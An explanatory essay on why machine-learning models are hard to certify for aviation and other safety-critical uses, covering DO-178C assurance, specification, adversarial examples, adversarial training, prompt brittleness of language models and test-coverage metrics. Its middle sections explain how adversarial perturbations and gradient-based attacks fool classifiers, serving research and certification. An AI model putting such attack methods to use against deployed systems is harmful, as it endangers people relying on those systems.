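# Why machine-learning models are hard to certify

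## What certification requires and how a trained model differs from ordinary software

Certification is a formal decision by an independent body that a product meets stated requirements for a stated use. Airliners, many medical devices and new car models need such a decision before they go into service. A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Engineers want these models in cockpits, cars and clinics because they handle tasks that hand-written code handles badly, such as finding a runway in a camera image or a tumour in a scan. Certifiers find them hard to approve because a small change to an input can alter a model's output, reviewers cannot easily check its inner workings as they would source code, and the model or its surroundings may change after approval.

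### What a certifier decides, and on what evidence

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) adopts a standard definition of certification, in which a third party gives written assurance that something conforms to specified requirements. The third party, which did not build the product, mostly reads evidence that the maker has gathered and decides whether that evidence justifies confidence.

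Aircraft can be certified without proof that failure is impossible. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the tolerable likelihood of a failure falls as its consequences get worse. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type. For flight controls, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives a limit of one loss of the function per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). No single failure may cause that loss.

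Engineers can estimate a hardware part's failure rate by running many copies and counting how often they break. Software does not wear out. A coding mistake is in every copy from the start and causes an error whenever an input triggers it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) quotes the main aviation software standard, DO-178C, which says the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Instead of measuring a failure rate, aviation therefore relies on what the FAA calls development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

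RTCA, a US standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed DO-178C in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the regulations. The amount of work depends on the software's assurance level, which is based on the worst effect the software could have if it malfunctioned.

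| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Of these, with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
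| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An independent check means that the person who verifies a requirement or a piece of code is not its author.

Developers working to these objectives produce a chain of linked requirements, code and tests. Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning when it descends below a set height with its landing gear up. The software team turns this into high-level requirements, then into detailed ones (read the gear switch, compare the measured height with the threshold), then into source code. Testers write cases for heights above, at and below the threshold, with the gear up and with it down, and record the results. Traceability is the ability to follow the links between these items in both directions. Following them down from the requirements reveals any requirement that no code fulfils, and following them up from the code reveals any line that serves no requirement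 and so might do something nobody asked for. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own. The applicant sends the FAA a core set of documents and keeps the rest ready for inspection.

DO-178C explains little of why this material should convince anyone. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018), NASA researchers working for the FAA, reconstructed the reasoning as an assurance case, which is a set of conclusions, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two. They found those arguments hard to identify in the standard. They also found that the whole case depends on the system requirements that the software team receives from outside. If those are wrong or incomplete, even perfect traceability only links the software to flawed requirements.

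### Certifying a product, a process or a single output

An aviation authority certifies a product, such as an aircraft type with its equipment installed, but most of the evidence for the software inside concerns how it was developed. According to Delseny and colleagues, certifiers take a developer's completion of a prescribed development process as assurance that the product complies. They contrast this with an approach in which the developer demonstrates a fixed set of properties of the finished product, by any method. This second approach would suit machine learning better in some ways, since the prescribed processes assume hand-written code. However, it is hard to show that the chosen properties cover everything that matters, and in 2021 no agreed list existed.

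Machine-learning researchers use "certification" in a much narrower sense. A robustness certificate is a proof that changing one particular input by up to a given amount will not alter the model's answer. A developer could collect thousands of these certificates for a model and still be far from getting approval to install it in an aircraft.

One might also treat a model as an operator and license it as states license drivers, with an examination, a supervised period and the threat of losing the license. Lohn considered this promising but a long way off. Human drivers differ from one another, so they seldom all share a flaw, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaws. But because the copies are identical, testers can study one model in far more depth than any authority could study each driver. On balance Lohn thought the software standards were a better fit, though trained models look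 very unusual by those standards.

### How training produces a model

A neural network, the most common kind of model in this debate, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In an image classifier, the inputs to the first layer are pixel values and the outputs of the last layer are scores for each possible label. A programmer writes short, reviewable code for this arithmetic, but the code does nothing useful until the weights have suitable values, and a large network has billions of weights.

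Training finds those values. In supervised learning, engineers collect pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), for instance an image and its correct label, and choose a loss function L that measures how far an answer is from the correct one. Starting from more or less random weights, written together as θ, the training program runs the network h on the examples and computes the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

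It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower this average, shifts all the weights a little in those directions, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Finally, engineers measure the network's accuracy on examples they kept out of training.

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a finished model and continues training on new, usually fewer, examples. Since all inputs pass through the same weights, an adjustment meant for one kind of input can also change the answers to others. Most certification work assumes a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed after approval, because a system that kept learning in service would no longer be the one the certifier assessed.

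A network can give wrong answers even if every line of its code is correct. Delseny and colleagues separate three sources of error. A network of the chosen size and shape may be unable to represent the desired behaviour exactly. The training examples are only a sample of what can occur. Training may also stop at weights that are not the best available. None of these is a programming mistake, the kind of fault that the DO-178C objectives are meant to catch. The standard relies on rigour instead of measurement because careful work is expected to leave few errors, but even careful training inherently leaves some.

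Tambon and colleagues describe ordinary software as deductive, because people write the rules that determine its behaviour, and machine learning as inductive, because the rules emerge from data. Lohn writes that designers of conventional automatic braking settle how it responds to radar and speed readings before anyone tests the car, whereas with AI the decision is made during use, after testing is over. This slightly overstates the difference for a frozen model, because its weights already determine its answer to every possible input when it is tested, although nobody chose those answers one by one and no document lists them.

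### The specification problem

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check. Delseny and colleagues tried to make "detect a pedestrian" that precise and could not. Their dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary defines "person" using "human", and each further definition relies on another undefined word. They concede that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It does little harm when the software receives a switch position or a height in feet, but a great deal when the input is a grid of pixel values, because a programmer cannot work out from the definition of a human which grids show one.

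Developers of machine-learning systems use examples in place of a written definition. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) make this point about runways in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*. No text can describe every way a runway may look in all weather and light and through every camera, so developers supply millions of images and rely on them to complete the requirement. The dataset then becomes part of the specification, and Delseny and colleagues conclude that it must meet the same standards as any other requirement, including correctness, completeness and consistency. Completeness is the hardest of these to check, because a reviewer can see that a page of requirements omits wheelchairs but won't notice that a million street scenes contain too few wheelchairs at dusk without thinking to look for them.

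A dataset can also specify too much. Delseny and colleagues mention the well-known case of a classifier for wolves and huskies that relied on snow in the background of the photos. Snow was a real regularity in the examples, and nothing marked it as irrelevant. In ordinary software, a similar reliance on snow would be a line of code that traces to no requirement, and a reviewer would have a fair chance of spotting it.

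The problem is worse for some networks than for others. An experimental ACAS Xu network for avoiding collisions between aircraft takes up about three megabytes and replaces a lookup table of about two gigabytes. It has few inputs, all with physical meanings, so engineers can use them to state requirements such as "no unnecessary turning advisories". The problem is worst in perception, where developers also most want to use machine learning.

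### Three premises behind an approval

In 2021 specialists were still working out what made machine-learning models hard to certify. A white paper by Delseny and colleagues divided the problem into seven challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. It came from a working group that the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse had set up with Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway SNCF and others. The group considered only models whose training ends before they enter service, and it said little about maintenance. A month later, SAE International published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a review of whether existing aerospace standards suit machine-learning development. Vidot and colleagues expected that the regulations could stay as they were, since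 these require only that a system perform its function safely in all foreseeable conditions. They saw the gap in the standards that developers use to show that a system meets this requirement.

The seven challenges overlap, and a shorter division brings out what an approval rests on. Evidence from before approval supports confidence afterwards only if three things hold:

- (a) results on the tested inputs carry over to the untested inputs that will occur in use;
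- (b) reviewers can examine the design and catch errors that the tests missed;
- (c) the item in service remains the item that the certifier approved, working in the conditions that the approval covers.

In the landing-gear example, all three are plausible. Every height below the threshold goes through the same comparison, so testing a few heights shows how the software handles the rest. A reviewer can read the comparison, and the code stays the same until someone issues a new version. With a trained model, brittleness undermines (a). Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model fail, show that a correct answer on one input guarantees little about very similar inputs. Opacity undermines (b), because people cannot tell from the weights what a model will do and why. Change undermines (c), because retraining and fine-tuning alter the model, and because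 the world drifts away from the training data even when the weights stay the same.

Each of these premises can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and certifiers have long accepted weaker versions when something else compensates for the weakness. Generalisation depends largely on how varied the inputs are. Delseny and colleagues point to a breast-cancer study with nearly 90,000 mammograms, all of the same part of the body and taken under a controlled procedure. A representative sample is at least conceivable in that setting, but they consider a similar approach futile for video from an open road unless the developer severely restricts the conditions of use.

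Modern processors are so complex that certifiers treat them partly as black boxes and rely instead on long and widespread service, a falling rate of newly found defects and a precisely defined instruction set. A network built for one task on one aircraft has no such history, so the processor precedent does not show that certifiers should accept the network's opacity. Delseny and colleagues would, however, let a model stay a black box where the safety assessment places no demands on it.

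Developers often change software after it has been approved. The FAA asks them for a change impact analysis, which identifies what a modification affects and what they must verify again. This is manageable for ordinary code because traceability links show which requirements and tests relate to a changed line. Fine-tuning a neural network may change every weight at once, and there are no links from individual weights to requirements.

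Delseny and colleagues suggest that if developers could formally prove that a finished component meets all its top-level requirements, certifiers might relax some of the earlier steps. They also suggest that weak verification at the end calls for more work earlier.

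## How small input changes alter a model's output

An image classifier's test results may not hold even for pictures that look the same as the ones tested. For almost any picture that an ordinary network labels correctly, researchers can find a nearly identical one that it mislabels.

### Definition

Write f(x) for the label that a model gives to an input x, such as a list of pixel values, and suppose that this label is correct. An adversarial example is a changed input x + δ for which

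f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ contains the change to each pixel value, ‖δ‖ measures the overall size of the change, and the perturbation size ε is the upper limit on ‖δ‖. The limit has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same, since a model should change its answer if a picture of a cat is turned into a picture of a dog.

Most image research uses the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a standard 8-bit image stores values in steps of 1/255, so a limit of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value by up to eight steps. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a limit on it allows either a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces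 a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. A driver would hardly notice that pixel, but the change probably exceeds a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 many times over.

A model is locally robust at an input x if no adversarial example exists within distance ε of x. A robustness certificate proves that none exists, which a failed search cannot do. Robust accuracy, the usual score in this field, is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and would still label correctly after any allowed change. Researchers cannot try every allowed change, so they run strong attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, because a better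 attack might cause more errors. One ordinary network in their study labelled 94.78% of normal test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8/255.

### Discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a wrong label they had chosen. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label, using the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a nearly identical copy that the network misclassified. They altered a random selection of photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average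 distortion was about 0.65% of the brightness range. Many altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so a second model may not be a reliable backup.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described a method that needs much less computation and illustrated it with a photograph of a panda. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reports that the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. Each pixel value had changed by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

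### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Changing the input from x to x + δ moves the score s by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. An attacker who wants to lower the score, and who may change each value by at most ε, should reduce every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one, each by the full ε. Every term then contributes −ε|wᵢ|, and none of them cancel. The largest possible movement is therefore

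ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · n · m

where m is the average absolute weight. The limit ε stays fixed as the number of inputs n grows, but the movement grows in proportion to n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the score can move by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. A two-class classifier typically turns its score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a probability of 95% corresponds to a score of about 2.94. Subtracting 5.9 leaves −2.96, so changing each pixel value by at most one step can lower the model's probability for the correct class from 95% to about 5%.

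Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If every pixel value moves one step up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. When all weights have size 0.01, the typical movement is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015, which is roughly 390 times smaller than the worst case and leaves the probability at 95%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly over short distances because of their usual components. If so, an attacker can use the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, as a substitute for the weights of a linear model. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The researchers tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25, which was large but left the digits readable.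 A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The success of such a crude method is good evidence that deep networks are nearly linear over short distances.

### Competing explanations

The linear account does not explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these patterns are real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average, so that the sign of g(x) tends to match the class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change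 to each image. Some features are useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns to use these features as readily as visible ones such as ears or tails.

Their main experiment tested whether a network could learn from fragile features alone. It used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. The researchers gave each training picture a new label, then altered the picture slightly so that an existing network agreed with that label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. When the new labels were random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, they gave all pictures of a class the same wrong label, so that everything visible in them pointed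 to a wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, so the useful information must have come from the slight alterations.

This result suggests that adversarial examples are not just meaningless quirks of one network, but it does not explain all of them. Ilyas and colleagues mention that the researcher Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the fragile features of normally trained networks become largely useless in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from pictures without labels. These features therefore look more like shortcuts tied to one style of training than general facts about cats and dogs.

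Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. They sampled the region that a network confidently labels "cat" by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost every point, so even a picture of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently labels "cat". In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, its expected squared distance from a random point is about 500 if it has few dimensions and about 50 if it has all 3,072.

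If the geometric account is right, networks whose regions have fewer dimensions should be more robust. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks, but it is only a correlation, and the sampling method may inflate the dimension count. Each search starts from noise and stops as soon as it succeeds, so the samples probably keep much of the noise's variety. The figure of 3,060 dimensions may therefore mostly reflect the fact that an input the network confidently labels "cat" lies near any starting point, without explaining why.

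In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that the vulnerability comes from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The direction for each feature then overlaps slightly with the directions for many others. These overlaps do little harm in normal use, when few features are active at once. But an attacker can change many features slightly so that their overlaps all shift one target in the same direction, which is the same linear sum at a deeper layer. Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network that represented 100 features with 20 units, where they could control the amount of superposition. More superposition made the network more vulnerable, and training it to withstand attacks reduced superposition. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, but an indirect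 measure suggested that robust versions had less of it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

The explanations are more compatible than their titles suggest. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects two of them: a network that learns to withstand attacks abandons fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. Researchers have not agreed on a single cause, but the evidence shows that adversarial examples are not accidents of a particular training run. Averaging several models might remove such accidents, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that it gave no significant protection. The relabelling experiment suggests why. Networks use fragile features because these help on ordinary images, so a certifier cannot take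 a higher score on ordinary tests as a sign that the problem has gone away.

### Changes that nobody intended

Inputs also change without an attacker, such as when fog rolls in, a camera shakes or tilts, or dirt collects on the lens. These changes usually alter pixel values by much more than ε. Rotating a picture of a white runway marking on dark tarmac by a few degrees switches pixels along every edge from dark to light, which is a maximum-norm change close to 1, although anyone would still recognise the scene. A model that withstands every change up to 8/255 may therefore still fail when the camera tilts slightly. Ilyas and colleagues cite rotation and common image corruptions, along with adversarial examples, as evidence of the "pervasive brittleness" of deep networks. In *VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust and ordinary image models, Bunzel (2026) cautions that scores against small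 worst-case changes may not carry over to corrupted images.

For a language model, a small input change is a typing error, a new layout or a rewording that leaves the question the same. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between equivalent prompt formats, and a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst wording for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work in which extra whitespace or a polite phrase changed a model's answers.

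In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on newer models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: errors within words and in spacing, stray characters before or after the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrase. No mathematical norm measures whether a sentence has kept its meaning, so they had a language model judge samples of every kind of change, and three experts checked the riskiest kinds. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

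| Model | Word errors and spacing | Stray characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The larger models handle stray characters far better than the smallest one, but they handle errors inside words only slightly better. Each figure is the worst result from several variants, so it overstates the effect of a typical typo. GPT-5 would probably do better with more reasoning. Both commercial models date from 2025.

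Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from the wording. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, always fails 20, and gets each of the other 20 right in half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 20 unstable questions contribute all of the variance due to wording, which is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or about 24% of the total. For some of the models they tested, this share reached about half, though it includes any randomness in the models' output because the researchers ran each prompt only once. They also found that a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, so a benchmark score from one fixed layout is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

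Some model behaviour is much less sensitive to rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what to protect first, such as whether to protect a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain, and found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices. The test covered only paraphrases that had passed a strict check that they kept the original meaning, and in *Brittlebench* paraphrasing also affected most models less than other kinds of change did. A developer would have to measure sensitivity separately for each use and each kind of change.

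### Adversarial training

The main defence is to attack the model during training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the examples as they stand. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the worst allowed change to each example:

min_θ (1/n) · Σ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(h_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Adversarial training looks for weights that minimize the loss under the most damaging input change an attacker is allowed to make. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The training program starts from a random change within the limit and calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value. It moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any total change above 8/255, and repeats this ten times. It then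 adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one. The search for damaging changes is also approximate, so the model learns to withstand the changes that the search finds, which may not be the worst ones.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, reduces errors on such inputs. In an early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error rate on altered images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise left the rate at 86% or more. But when the network did misclassify an altered image, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Later fine-tuning can also weaken the protection.

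Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, the main public ranking, with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model on each benchmark. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

| Benchmark | Limit on the change | Robust accuracy | Same model, normal images | Best ordinary model, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
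| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so better ones may exist outside it. The last column also somewhat overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have a different design. The 30 robust ImageNet models are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. Adversarial training therefore leads to more errors on normal inputs but fewer under attack, which makes it a poor choice if attacks are unlikely.

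The features account predicts this loss of accuracy, since a network that stops using fragile features gives up useful information. The loss may not be inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training does not find it. Bunzel also found that the accuracy gap on real benchmarks has narrowed.

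Larger models and more data are unlikely to close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data, and their fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They estimated that reaching human performance with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because changes of up to 8/255 had altered roughly a tenth of them so much that the label no longer fitted. The best score of 75% should therefore be judged against a practical ceiling of about 90%, not 100%.

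Many published defences have failed when tested against attackers who knew how they worked. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a retest of more than 50 defended models, which found that robustness had been overstated by over ten percentage points in most cases.

A model can be robust to small input changes and still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the images designed around it. The average had to be 50%, because when two models choose opposite labels, exactly one of them agrees with any given person. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in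 making the images. On these deliberately difficult images, those models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Whether worst cases matter in service

Sceptics object that in ordinary use, pixels do not change in ways tailored to a network's weights, and the measurements largely support them. In the linear example, random one-step noise would have to push the score almost 200 times further than it typically does to change the answer. Szegedy and colleagues found much the same with real networks. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.065 made one of their digit classifiers fail on every image, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. In another test, accuracy was still 51% with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. Robust accuracy is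 therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in use. A network with 0% robust accuracy may still do as well in use as it did in ordinary tests, provided that conditions stay the same and nobody attacks it.

The objection is weaker where strangers can reach the input. OpenAI describes an adversarial image that still made a classifier label a washer as a safe after someone printed it on normal paper and photographed it with a phone. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a speed sign with an altered digit 3 and note that some modern cars have misread signs. The threat depends heavily on where the model is used, since anyone can put a sticker on a road sign but few people can tamper with the signal between a cockpit camera and its computer. The objection hardly applies to language models, because typing errors and stray spaces are common.

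Even if adversarial examples rarely occur by chance, their existence means that a model that handles the tested inputs correctly may still fail on similar ones. Suppose a runway detector passes a test of 10,000 images. Its developers cannot conclude that all similar images are safe. They can only argue statistically that the images in service will resemble those in the test and that failures among them are rare enough. For a critical aircraft function, they would have to quantify "rare enough", which they cannot do from attack results.

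## Why tests cannot cover the space of inputs

A test set of 10,000 images is tiny compared with the input space, the set of all inputs that a model could receive. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST digits, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, which allows 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, different images. A prompt of 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. A computer testing a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

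Nearly all of these pictures are noise that no camera would produce, so the raw count overstates the problem. The pictures that could occur in use are still far too many to test, and nobody can list them.

### How testers group inputs

Ordinary software has vast input spaces too. A function that compares two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, yet engineers can test it well with a handful. They divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program treats alike, and try a few values from each class and at its edges. The source code helps them check the grouping. In the landing-gear warning, the line that compares the height with the threshold marks exactly where one class ends and the next begins.

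A neural network runs the same multiplications and additions whether a picture shows a 3 or an 8, so no line of its code separates the two cases. The closest thing to a branch is the function inside each unit. The most common one, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero, so each unit is either on or off. All inputs that switch on the same units go through the same linear formula, so a tester could treat each on-off pattern as a class of inputs.

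This grouping fails for two reasons. First, there are too many patterns. The smallest of ten digit classifiers that Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained for *Testing Deep Neural Networks* had only 152 units between its input and output layers, but that allows up to 2¹⁵², or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, patterns, even if many of them never occur. Second, two pictures with the same pattern can get different labels, because the label with the highest score can change while the formula stays the same.

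### Structural coverage in ordinary code

Testers also measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that ran at least once. Aviation's level A rule that each condition must change a decision's outcome on its own is a stricter measure, known as modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose the landing-gear warning must sound if the gear is up or its sensor has failed, and the aircraft is also below the set height. Four tests are enough:

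| Test | Gear up | Sensor failed | Below set height | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the gear, tests 3 and 4 only in the sensor, and tests 1 and 4 only in the height. In each pair the warning changes. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", tests 2 and 4 would fail. Trying every combination would take eight tests here. For a decision with ten conditions it would take 1,024, while MC/DC may need only 11.

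These measures do not carry over to neural networks. Processing a single image runs almost every line of a network's code, so one test gives almost complete statement coverage. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) points out that full MC/DC is either trivial or intractable, depending on the network's activation function. Tanh has no branches, so there is nothing to cover. ReLU puts a branch in every unit, and the number of branch combinations multiplies with each added unit.

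### Coverage measures for networks

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which measures the share of neurons, rather than lines of code, that a set of tests activates. A neuron counts as activated if at least one test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold. The idea is that a neuron no test has activated may hold behaviour that nobody has seen.

High neuron coverage turned out to be easy to reach. According to Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Sun and colleagues showed that 25 randomly chosen MNIST images bring a digit classifier close to 100% neuron coverage while many errors remain undetected. *DeepXplore* reports that all 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the units in three networks. The threshold for counting a neuron as covered probably explains most of the difference. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in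 *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran the same 10,000 images through one small network and got 100% coverage with a threshold of 0, but only 24% with a threshold of 0.75. In another of their tests, 800 images of a single digit were enough for 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.

Researchers have since proposed finer measures. Multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each unit produced on the training data into, say, 1,000 sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts the units that tests push outside their training range. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating each unit as a decision and the units in the layer before it as its conditions. In their strictest version, a pair of inputs covers a pair of units if switching from one input to the other changes the on/off state of both units and of no other unit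 in the earlier layer. This avoids the explosion of combinations, because the number of unit pairs grows only with the product of the sizes of neighbouring layers. Using a program that searched for suitable inputs, they covered 87% to 100% of the unit pairs in their ten digit classifiers, and 6% to 19% of the input pairs the program produced were adversarial examples.

### Whether coverage predicts defects

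A coverage measure is useful to a certifier only if test sets with higher coverage expose errors better. Early studies seemed to confirm this, because coverage rose when researchers added adversarial images to a test set. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) pointed out that adding any kind of image might raise coverage. Their initial set of 5,000 ordinary images gave one network a multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

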